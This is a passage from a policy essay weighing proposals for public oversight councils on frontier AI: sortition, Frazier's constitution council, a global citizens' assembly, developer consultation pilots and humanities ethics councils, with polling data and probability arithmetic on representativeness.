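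A supporter can accept that nobody has special authority. When people disagree about values and none of them has a better claim to decide, a fair procedure gives weight to more than one person's view. (Some philosophers do claim moral expertise, which is a separate dispute.)

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) suggests handling the factual problem by dividing the work. Members of the public could state which reasons matter to them, and experts could then add reasons the public had missed or veto particular ones. Suppose the question is how frankly a model should discuss a serious illness. Members of the public might value honesty but worry about frightening people. Doctors could add that a prognosis based on incomplete test results is often wrong. The arrangement works only if experts confine their vetoes to factual mistakes, since an unlimited veto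 would give the decision back to them.

### Varied groups notice what uniform ones miss

People with different training and experience notice different problems. Staff at AI developers have fairly similar training. A more varied group of reviewers would therefore catch problems that the staff miss.

The best-known support for this argument is a mathematical result. Hong and Page (2004) set it out in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which models a group looking for the best answer to a problem. Each possible answer x has a value V(x), and one answer, x*, has the highest value. Each solver follows a search rule φ. Starting from x, the solver looks for improvements until it gets stuck at an answer φ(x). In the simplest kind of group, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops when no member can improve the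 answer.

The theorem has four conditions:

1. Solvers are competent: no solver ever makes an answer worse, so V(φ(x)) is at least V(x).
2. The problem is hard: no solver reaches x* from every starting point.
3. Solvers are diverse: for every answer except x*, at least one solver can find an improvement.
4. A single solver has the best average result.

Under these conditions, Hong and Page prove that a group of N₁ solvers picked at random beats the best N₁ from a larger random pool of N, for some values of N₁ and N. A large enough random group will contain every type of solver, so some member can always improve the answer until the group reaches x*. But in the finite version of the model, if the pool is very large, its best N₁ members will all be copies of the top solver. They get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one of them alone.

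Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they arranged 2,000 answers in a circle and gave each a random value from 0 to 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. With steps of up to 12, groups of ten randomly chosen solvers scored 94.5 on average, while a group of the ten best individual solvers scored 92.6. Hong and Page summarized this as "diversity trumps ability". The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson later used their work to support democracy over rule by experts.

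In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues that the theorem shows very little. Technicalities aside, she explains, Hong and Page assume that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails, so the full set must beat copies of the best one. She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die, where each throw adds a copy of the solver that comes up. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group containing all six. After 10,000 throws, the best 50 solvers will almost certainly be copies of the same one. The theorem relies on these copies, so an employer could not apply it to a pool of real job applicants.

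Thompson also found that the theorem fails if two answers can have the same value, though an extra condition fixes this. She argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, a familiar idea in computer science. The groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group.

Others have defended the result. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomness. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), ran the simulation 1,000 times with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6 percent of the time. They also report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, contrary to Thompson's finding.

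In the original simulation, the values are completely random, so a solver that does well on one problem has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues say such a solver is lucky and shouldn't be called an expert. Their more important result came from giving neighbouring answers similar values, so that skill carried over between related problems. Groups of experts then typically beat the more diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is more sceptical, concluding from its own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. *Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023) supports Thompson by proving simple versions of the theorem without using probability.

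Two conditions of Hong and Page's theorem fit an oversight council poorly. The first is that solvers never make an answer worse, but a council member who misunderstands a test result can make a decision worse. The second is that all solvers share one value function, so they agree on which answers are better. Council members who disagree about how much risk to accept don't share one, so the theorem doesn't apply to their disagreement.

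Even without the theorem, outsiders might notice risks that a company's testers miss. A teacher, for example, might think of a way pupils could misuse a model. But a developer could get the same benefit by hiring more varied testers or paying outsiders to look for faults. Hong and Page also distinguish differences in problem-solving from differences in race, gender or age, so filling seats by demographic category wouldn't automatically produce the variety they studied. They warn that groups with varied social identities often have more conflict and less trust.

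### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, objects to the broader campaign for public participation in AI. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions. He also thinks it uses resources in ways that cause injustice, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

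An open process may give the most influence to people who already have plenty, because a retired lawyer can attend a three-hour hearing more easily than a parent with two jobs. Consultation about AI also uses public money that could go to other problems. Paying participants for their time and childcare would reduce the inequality but use more of that money.

Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leave AI to the companies. In the United States, that might mean requiring the federal testing centre, CAISSI, to resume publishing its assessments and to explain its work to Congress. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally, identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible at first but mistaken. They also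 note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means.

Himmelreich's objections apply better to mass participation than to a small council, which would take up little of most people's time. His objection about duplicating existing institutions does apply to a council. Those institutions performed badly in 2026, when the administration improvised its restrictions on frontier models and silenced its own testing centre. Supporters of a council can cite this as proof of a gap, while Himmelreich's approach favours repairing the institutions that failed. Repair seems preferable where it is politically possible, because those institutions are already somewhat accountable to voters.

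### A council or some other form of accountability?

Other institutions could address much of the concern raised in the five arguments. Legislators have a better claim than appointees to settle conflicts of values because voters can remove them. Liability law gives companies a financial reason to consider strangers their products might harm, and courts can compel a company to disclose evidence. An independent inspector could counter commercial bias.

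None of these arguments requires a council in particular. The better case for one is that the alternatives have practical gaps. A legislature can set a general limit on risk, but it can't examine every model in the weeks before release. A court usually acts after the harm. The hospital patient would have to prove that a particular model helped the attacker, and no court could recall an open model that people had already downloaded. National institutions also give little help to people abroad. A patient in Kenya has no vote in congressional elections and might struggle to bring a case in California.

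A council could review a decision before the developer carried it out, publish its reasons and include people from several countries. A regulator with public hearings and foreign advisers could do most of this too. The case for reserved public seats therefore rests on whether they would lead to better decisions than an accountable agency would make, or to decisions that people had more reason to accept. The answer depends partly on how such bodies perform in practice.

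### What Americans have told pollsters

Polls in 2026 found wide support for caution about AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27 percent thought the pace was "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stayed under human control. A Vanderbilt University poll found that 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

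In the Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 57 percent supported immediate federal regulation and 63 percent supported a pause. The pause covered data centres as well as AI development, so someone who mainly wanted to stop a nearby data centre could have supported it without having a view on frontier models. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises the network's September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

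One poll question came fairly close to the powers of an oversight council. In June the AI Policy Institute, based in Washington, asked 1,007 likely voters whether the government should put the most advanced models through a "formal review process" before any wide release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported 68 percent support, including 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats. However, the question was about review by the government, and a council, an agency or a single official could run a "formal review process".

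Americans agree less about who should set the rules. Balara's December 2025 report for Fox News is titled *Voters say go slow on AI development but don't know who should steer* (2025). In January, 63 percent of 1,005 registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). People can doubt that the government will do the job well and still want it to act. In another Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

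Poll results also appear to conflict on the choice between federal and state government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by a consumer advocacy group, reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since wanting a government to lead is different from trusting it, but citing only one of them would be misleading.

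The poll that seems most favourable to public representation is one of the hardest to interpret. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties thought the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The poll surveyed 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Few people are likely to choose billionaires over the public, and the public could decide through elections instead of a council. Respondents also ranked AI last among 13 issues, so many of them may not have firm views on how to govern it.

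These answers are weak evidence of support for a council in particular. People with little trust in the federal government might prefer an independent council, but they might equally prefer state regulators or the courts. A more useful poll would describe a council's members and powers, offer an agency and the courts as alternatives, and mention likely drawbacks, such as a useful medical model reaching patients several months later.

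## Who could speak for the public, and how would they be chosen?

Polls can show what people want from AI governance, but a council needs people to fill its public seats. How these members are chosen affects whose approval they need, and so who could capture the council. The main methods are appointment, nomination by organised groups, election and selection by lot.

### Four ways to fill the public seats

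Appointment is the easiest method to arrange. A company, a minister or the existing council picks the members, and can look for skills that a lottery might not supply. But appointees answer to whoever can reappoint or dismiss them, so the appointer is best placed to capture the council. A developer could choose people who rarely criticise it, and a president could choose loyal supporters.

Rules about membership and terms reduce this danger. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Andrew Reddie, who teaches public policy at Berkeley, suggest such rules for an appointed federal commission on the government's own use of AI (*The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, 2026). They borrow the rules from the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges. No party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats, and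 members would serve staggered six-year terms and could be removed only for cause. But appointees protected this way may still have little in common with the public.

Organised groups could nominate members instead. A trade union might send someone who knows how AI affects office work. The Federation of American Scientists points to the patient representatives who advise the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for AI. The agency finds them partly through patient organisations, though it also takes open applications and vets the people it selects.

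A nominee answers to the group that nominated them, which can brief them, follow their votes and withdraw its support. Groups are open to capture too, since a developer could donate to one that has a seat to fill. Whoever decides which groups may nominate members also has much of the power they would have if they appointed the members directly. People who share an interest but have no organisation, such as the future victims of a cyberattack, have no one to represent them.

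Elections give the clearest accountability, since voters can remove members they dislike. But someone must first decide who can vote. If a developer's users elect the council, people who never use the model but are harmed by its misuse have no vote. According to *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), Facebook (now Meta) once let users vote on some of its policies, but the effort failed because of low turnout. When few people vote, a small, well-funded campaign can win. The AI industry has already opposed one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, and a council election would matter to it much more than most congressional seats do.

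Selection by lot, also called sortition, resembles jury selection. Organisers draw names at random, usually adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen this way that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide, but concedes that they are slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale up.

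Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the organisation, told the Denizen podcast that assembly members don't think about re-election because they can't stand for it. They also don't need campaign money, so lobbyists have less to offer them. Frazier and Reddie add that "no one can pack a lottery".

But nobody can vote out a member chosen by lot who stops reading the documents or befriends the company's staff. Such members can claim to speak for the public only because, as a group, they resemble it. Few people would ever get a turn. In *Representing European citizens*, a GLOBALCIT debate about a European assembly, critics object that each of the union's 500 million citizens would have a tiny chance of selection. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a council of 100 would give each about a 1 in 2.7 million chance per draw. With a new draw every two years for 60 years, the chance would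 rise to about 1 in 90,000. One contributor to the European debate would allow up to 5,000 or even 10,000 members, who would mostly work in small committees.

Anyone who wants to influence a council chosen by lot would probably focus on its organisers, who send the invitations, set the agenda, pick the expert witnesses and often help write the final report. Researchers have only recently begun to study the organisers' role in assemblies. A study of the 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which The Living Library summarises, describes organisers balancing the ideals of deliberation against practical limits.

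### How closely would a random council resemble the public?

If council members are chosen at random, whether a small group is represented depends heavily on the council's size. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a random draw of n people includes none of its members is (1 − p)ⁿ. A group that is 2 percent of the population would have about a 13 percent chance of being left off a council of 100 (0.98¹⁰⁰) and about a 78 percent chance of being left off a council of 12 (0.98¹²).

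A similar calculation shows how often a minority view would win by luck. Suppose 40 percent of the population opposes letting a model give detailed medical advice. The chance that exactly k of n randomly chosen members oppose it is C(n, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding the chances for every k greater than n/2 gives the chance that opponents hold a majority of seats.

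| Outcome of a purely random draw | 12 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| A group that is 2 percent of the population has no member | 78 percent | 13 percent |
| A view held by 40 percent of people has a majority | 16 percent | 2 percent |
| A view held by 40 percent of people has exactly half the seats | 18 percent | 1 percent |

A council of 12 is too small for a lottery alone to make it representative. The view most people hold would fail to get a majority of new members about one time in three, though deliberation may later change their minds.

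Organisers can improve on pure chance by reserving a set number of places for each group. On a council of 100, a group that is 2 percent of the population would get two places. On a council of 12, its fair share would be about a quarter of a place, so the organisers must either leave it out or give it several times its share. They can balance the council only on the traits they decide to count.

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone invited accepts, and most people don't. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, ran an assembly on AI-generated scam advertisements. By Tang's account, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and thousands of people volunteered. A lottery then chose 447 of them to match the country's demographics. If fewer than 10,000 people volunteered, more than 95 percent of the messages produced no volunteer.

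A low acceptance rate matters mainly when the people who accept differ from those who decline, and people who worry about AI have more reason to give up their weekends to discuss it. Suppose 40 percent of people want strict limits on AI and accept invitations twice as often as everyone else. They would make up 57 percent of the volunteers, which would raise their chance of a majority on a council of 100 from about 2 percent to about 91 percent. Matching the council to the population by age and region would do little to correct this if people of the same age and region disagree about AI.

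Organisers can pay members, cover childcare and require employers to release them, as many places do for jurors. They can also ask volunteers a few questions about AI and choose members so that the mix of answers roughly matches a good poll of the public. These measures matter even more for a standing council, because many people who would give up a weekend would refuse a two-year term.

### Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council

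In June 2026 Frazier proposed using selection by lot to influence the values that AI models follow. His People's AI Constitution Council would work in stages:

1. A lottery selects a representative group of 100 people from across the United States for two-year terms.
2. Members spend three months learning the fundamentals of AI and then the latest thinking on model constitutions. Experts in government and industry compile the materials, probably with a central role for CAISSI, the federal testing centre, which Frazier calls by its earlier name, CAISI.
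3. Frontier developers, nonprofits and university programmes submit candidate constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too if they collect at least 100,000 electronic signatures.
4. CAISSI checks that no candidate lacks key components or poses undue risks, and evaluates how models trained under each one perform.
5. The council selects three constitutions. It doesn't draft them.
6. The government makes adoption of one of the three a condition for federal contracts.
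7. The choices stand for two years. If new capabilities make a constitution inadequate, CAISSI can reconvene the council and suggest amendments. The next council can keep, amend or replace what it inherits.

Choosing among finished constitutions is a sensible task for laypeople because it takes less expertise than writing one. Approving three also gives agencies some choice and makes it less likely that one faction's favourite becomes the only standard.

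No developer would have a legal duty to obey the council. A company could give up the federal contracts or sell other customers a model trained on different values. Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative contracts, and he thinks large firms and nonprofits would also come to prefer models that meet the federal standard. His council could therefore have real influence over models' values, if somebody checks whether each model follows its constitution. It would have no say over how fast a company develops AI, when it releases a model or who gets access to dangerous capabilities.

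Control of the agenda is a more serious weakness. Developers would write some of the candidate constitutions, industry experts would help write the briefing, and a federal agency, CAISSI, would vet both. Frazier gives CAISSI no vote on the final selection, but it could still influence the outcome by eliminating candidates beforehand. The White House has already stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, and a future administration could press it to find undue risk in a constitution that the president disliked. The route for public submissions offers some protection, although a national organisation could collect the required 100,000 signatures far more easily than a group of neighbours could.

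Frazier's design could guard against this without changing its main features. The council could hire its own staff, call its own witnesses and publish everything its members read. People who disagree about AI could write competing briefings, much as opposing lawyers address a jury. CAISSI could also publish its reasons for rejecting a candidate and let the council overrule the rejection.

Frazier and Reddie's later proposal, from July, also relies on public panels chosen by lot, but these panels would set a benchmark for the models the government buys. A panel would consider hypothetical cases, such as whether to declare war or how to resolve a legal dispute, and give a decision with reasons. Models would get the same materials. Agencies would give a significant preference to the model whose decisions and reasons most resembled the panel's. Committees of experts and members of the public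 would write the cases and keep them sealed until the test, so that developers couldn't train for them.

The two writers acknowledge that lay competence is limited. A model would score well by sharing the public's mistakes and lose points for reasoning its way to a better answer. For technical questions, they propose that experts on the committees set out the facts and competing arguments, and that the panel then make the judgement. They concede that in the most specialised fields, a lay panel will follow whichever expert framing is most persuasive. The panel is therefore least independent in those fields.

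Lay panels have handled some demanding subjects. Frazier and Reddie cite deliberation on electoral reform in British Columbia and constitutional change in Ireland. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board of residents that included a nun and a nurse reviewed DNA research in 1976 and proposed safeguards much like the scientists' own, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). But the Irish assemblies' best-known questions, on same-sex marriage and abortion, were mostly about values. On a question of fact, such as whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen, a lay panel would have to rely on experts' estimates, and the experts should tell the panel where their estimates differ.

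### A global assembly that rivals could trust

Frazier's council would represent one country, though its choices could affect people in many others. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 23 September 2026) proposes a worldwide assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, has long argued for citizens' assemblies. She and Tang argue that this one could slow frontier AI, which public statements by chief executives can't do.

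Their argument starts from that month's calls by Dario Amodei and other executives to slow down. Each developer fears that its rivals will overtake it if it slows down, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. The international rivalry makes the domestic one harder to stop, because American companies and officials can oppose binding rules by saying that China would win.

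Many people see this kind of race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers the stag but will settle for the hare if he doubts the others will stay. Here the stag represents a pace slow enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare represents the temporary lead a company or country gets by racing.

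Whether a developer slows down can depend heavily on how much it trusts its rivals. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a developer, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. If q is the chance that every rival slows down, slowing down is the better choice when 10q is greater than 4, which means q must be above 40 percent. A developer with one rival needs only moderate confidence in it. With four rivals, each independently 75 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, so the developer races. If each is 80 percent likely, the chance is about 41 percent, and the developer narrowly prefers to slow down. A small gain in confidence about each rival can therefore change what every developer does. In a prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing, because racing would be the better choice even if every rival were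 certain to slow down.

Landemore and Tang say that a slowdown needs assurance more than it needs a world government with the power to coerce. Assurance requires verification and a witness that every party finds credible. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply some of the verification. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators the developer engages, especially if they measure the developer against its own risk thresholds, and a rival government has even less. People chosen by lot from many countries would have no product to sell, and no single company or government would have picked them.

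In an August essay, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had described how a global process could get started quickly. It would have three tiers:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask huge numbers of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution for AI.
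2. People would then discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a concluding global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

She compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the document, but governments and campaigners could cite it. Countries or companies that ignored it would lose standing and perhaps access to joint research or chips.

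The plan is fast because it uses the companies' reach, but this also makes it vulnerable, because the developers would be running a consultation about their own powers. Landemore accepts that the first tier would leave out people who don't use these products, and that models aren't neutral editors. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any of the societies surveyed. She suggests using several models to record their disagreements, although a few companies would control all of them. The later tiers, which would take years, would have to correct these faults.

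In a proposal closer to an external oversight council, Landemore and John Tasioulas also suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly join or replace OpenAI's appointed board members, according to an article on Democracy Without Borders. An assembly with a board's powers could see the company's records and make binding decisions, which an assembly outside the company could do only if the company or a law allowed it.

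Whether a trusted witness would be enough depends on what governments want. The Eunews opinion article *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports how governments responded to Amodei's call. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in reply to Amodei's wish to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Politicians may talk this way and still prefer a shared slowdown to a race. But if either government would rather win than slow down together, a witness can't make it cooperate, because the race isn't a stag hunt for that government.

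Verification is difficult too. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion piece in the newsletter The Dossier, argues that nobody could check whether China was keeping to an agreed pace, because AI development doesn't emit gases that a satellite could detect and inspectors couldn't verify what companies under an authoritarian government were doing. It also objects that the people who want a slowdown would end up staffing the body in charge of it. Selection by lot is a good answer to the staffing objection, but it doesn't help with inspection. Assembly members can't find a hidden data centre and would depend on technical evaluators to tell them what each side was doing. The assembly could, however, choose the evaluators and thresholds neutrally.

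An assembly that recruited members in China would probably need Beijing's permission, and members from any authoritarian country could face reprisals when they returned home. Secret ballots would give them some protection. A global assembly of 100 people would also be too small to include someone from each of nearly 200 countries, even if organisers balanced the draw by region. Kenya has about 0.7 percent of the world's population, so a purely random draw would include no Kenyans about half the time.

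A large assembly can't meet each time a developer wants to release a model. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that assemblies could set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. A global assembly could also agree on the conditions for a slowdown before anyone needs one. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, report that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, which might provide a practical base for this, although it was to begin with climate change.

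### What have public deliberations on AI changed?

Several developers have already asked the public for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered constitutional principles from roughly 1,000 Americans for a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trained a model on these principles and compared it with one that followed the constitution its own staff had written. By Landemore's account, the publicly sourced version gave less biased answers in some areas. This suggests that public input can shape a working model without ruining it, but it doesn't show that the public would choose well on harder questions, such as whether to release a model capable of cyberattacks.

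The experiment produced a changed model, but it didn't lead Anthropic to give the public a regular role. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, its main model. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. In 2025 Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. The participants didn't deliberate with one another, and the survey excluded people who don't use Claude. Landemore doesn't credit the survey with any change to the constitution.

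OpenAI started its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in 2023. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and ten received grants to build prototypes of ways to consult the public. Each grant was worth $100,000, according to Granted, a directory of funding. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project also surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans that year. Before the final report was finished, Tang interpreted the results as showing that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

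OpenAI reported a more direct effect in August 2025. It said it had asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and had changed parts of its Model Spec, which serves as its constitution, where their views differed from it. The company still decided which differences to act on.

In 2022 Meta ran the largest deliberation of any of the developers, working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. It brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants, who discussed how open chatbots should be with users, cultural sensitivities and how long companies should keep data. These forums showed that a company can organise real discussion across many countries. But Landemore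 describes the AI forums as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and she names no product or policy that Meta changed because of them.

Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the work with Stanford has since grown into a consortium of several companies. Kris Rose worked on Meta's programme, so he has reason to think well of it. He also lists newer American projects, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and the state programme Engaged California. In May 2026 Engaged California began asking residents how automation affects their work. Tang said it could inform California's legal or economic response to frontier developers (transcript on archive.tw, 2026). Rose presents all of these as ways to bring public input into policy, and he doesn't report that any of them led a developer to change a model.

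Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements had a clearer effect. Its 447 members met in 44 virtual rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. They recommended labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slowing down the services of companies that didn't comply. Tang says that 85 percent of the members agreed, that a law passed with support from several parties, and that impersonation advertisements on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94 percent by 2025. Tang led the ministry responsible, so independent confirmation would make these figures more credible. It is also unclear how much the assembly contributed to the drop, because legislators might have passed a similar law without it.

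In another conversation on archive.tw, Tang says that Taiwan's ministry now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk and draws its members from people harmed by that category of system. This makes the assemblies somewhat less representative of the whole population, but their members have experienced the problem.

Taiwan's project differed from the companies' projects mainly in who received the recommendations. In Taiwan they went to legislators who could force companies to act. In the company projects they went to the companies whose decisions were in question, which could use what they liked and drop the rest. Frazier uses the term "participation washing" for consultations that are only for show. The companies may well have been sincere, since useful research also begins with pilots. But a company gets good publicity from a pilot even if it ignores the advice.

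Government sponsorship doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. Neblo, Esterling and Lazer (2026), in *From Participatory Experiments to Democratic Infrastructure*, agree that ordinary citizens can improve policy, but they warn that reformers often make progress with one set of officials and lose it when those officials leave. They would build public deliberation into existing representative institutions before expanding it to the national level. For an AI council, that could mean a panel chosen by lot that reports to a congressional committee, with a law requiring the committee to answer each recommendation. A developer that set up its own panel could promise, before the first meeting, to adopt each recommendation or explain its refusal by a published deadline.

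## What would scholars of the humanities add?

A random draw of 100 Americans would probably include a schoolteacher, but almost certainly no moral philosopher or historian of technology. So anyone who wants scholars on a council has to reserve seats for them and explain why. The explanation depends on what "humanities interests" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

Some people who want humanities scholars on the council want them for their expertise. Ethicists study moral arguments, historians know how earlier societies handled dangerous machines, and lawyers know how to write rules that different people will apply consistently. A scholar of religion can predict how believers will react to a model's answers about burial, and a linguist might notice that a safeguard written in English fails in Yoruba. A council that wants this expertise should choose members for competence,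 perhaps from nominations by learned societies.

Others mean a concern for human dignity and what gives a life meaning. This concern isn't exclusive to any profession, and a hospice nurse may have thought about it more than a professor has. If the council's remit included it, every member would have to address it, which seems better than leaving it to one member. If a council reserved seats for this purpose, religious communities would have a strong claim to some of them, and someone would have to decide which communities.

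"Representing the humanities" can also mean representing writers, artists and teachers as groups that AI affects. These members would represent stakeholders, so unions and guilds should choose them, and they needn't be scholars. Some would have money at stake. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A novelist with a claim in that case would know the harm firsthand but should probably abstain from a vote on training data.

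### The American Enterprise Institute's council

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, runs a Council on AI Ethics made up mostly of humanities scholars. Its 19 members include philosophers, theologians and legal scholars, along with a professor of engineering and an Air Force officer.

In *Off-Loading Ourselves*, the council's founding statement, Boyd observes that most AI councils start by asking what to do about AI and take positions on job losses, bias or the trade-off between speed and safety. He would start with "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" He expects a pluralistic society to give many answers, and hopes that asking will help people see their choices more clearly.

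This order makes sense for decisions such as whether a model should write a pupil's essay, which a developer can't make without some view of what essays are for. It makes less sense for others, because people who disagree completely about human nature can agree that a model shouldn't help anyone make a pathogen, and a council might have only 30 days to review a release.

The AEI council has no power over any developer. It can publish advice, but it can't inspect a model, and no developer has promised to answer it.

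### The bioethics council behind it

AEI took inspiration from the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001. Leon Kass, a physician and scholar at the University of Chicago, chaired it until 2005. Two members of the AEI council, Yuval Levin and Carter Snead, worked on the staff of Bush's council. Bush's order told members to set out competing moral positions fully and not to worry too much about consensus. At their first meeting, they discussed "The Birth-Mark", Nathaniel Hawthorne's story about a scientist who kills his wife while trying to remove her one blemish.

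In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the members of the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously opposed cloning to produce children. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, and seven would have allowed it under regulation. Congress enacted neither proposal.

The dispute over membership came to a head in February 2004, when the White House replaced the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Both had voted with the seven. Officials said that their terms had expired. Blackburn, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed that the administration wanted fewer dissenters, and more than 100 scientists and ethicists protested. Kass denied any political motive. Whoever was right, a president who could choose the members at will had no way to prove that he hadn't chosen them for their opinions. (Membership also helped bring down the council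 that Google set up in 2019.)

The council had some effect on policy. In 2005 it described possible ways to get versatile stem cells without destroying embryos, and in 2007 Bush ordered health officials to consider those techniques. In 2006 Congress banned the use of tissue from pregnancies started to supply it, much as the council had recommended two years earlier. But both measures suited Bush, who had settled his main stem cell policy before the council first met. It is hard to find a case in which the council changed his mind. Barack Obama dissolved the council in 2009, and his spokesman said the new administration wanted a body that offered practical policy options.

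### Vallor's argument from history

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, made a humanities argument to a US Senate committee well before the current proposals. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, Vallor (2023) agreed that those with power over the public should answer to it, but also warned of a danger that no test of a model would detect. Executives who call AI superhuman encourage people to think that human judgement is obsolete, and people who believe this may stop trying to govern AI at all.

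Her historical example was the steamboat. In the nineteenth century, steam engines exploded in ways that even experts often couldn't predict or explain. The US government began to regulate them anyway in 1838. Its first attempts failed to create the right incentives, and it took decades of revision to make steamboats reliably safe. The example is good evidence that governments can regulate a machine before engineers fully understand it. The comparison is weaker on timing, since regulators had decades to learn from accidents that each harmed one boat, while a frontier model can reach millions of users within days.

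Vallor recommended impact assessments with participation from affected groups, independent audits, and better ways for victims to obtain redress. She didn't ask for a council, and a legislature could adopt all of these measures without giving philosophers a seat on an oversight body. She also told the senators that many warnings of human extinction were "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound", which several leading AI researchers and executives dispute. Philosophical training isn't enough to settle that disagreement, so a council would still need technical members.

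### A king's principles and a pope's letter

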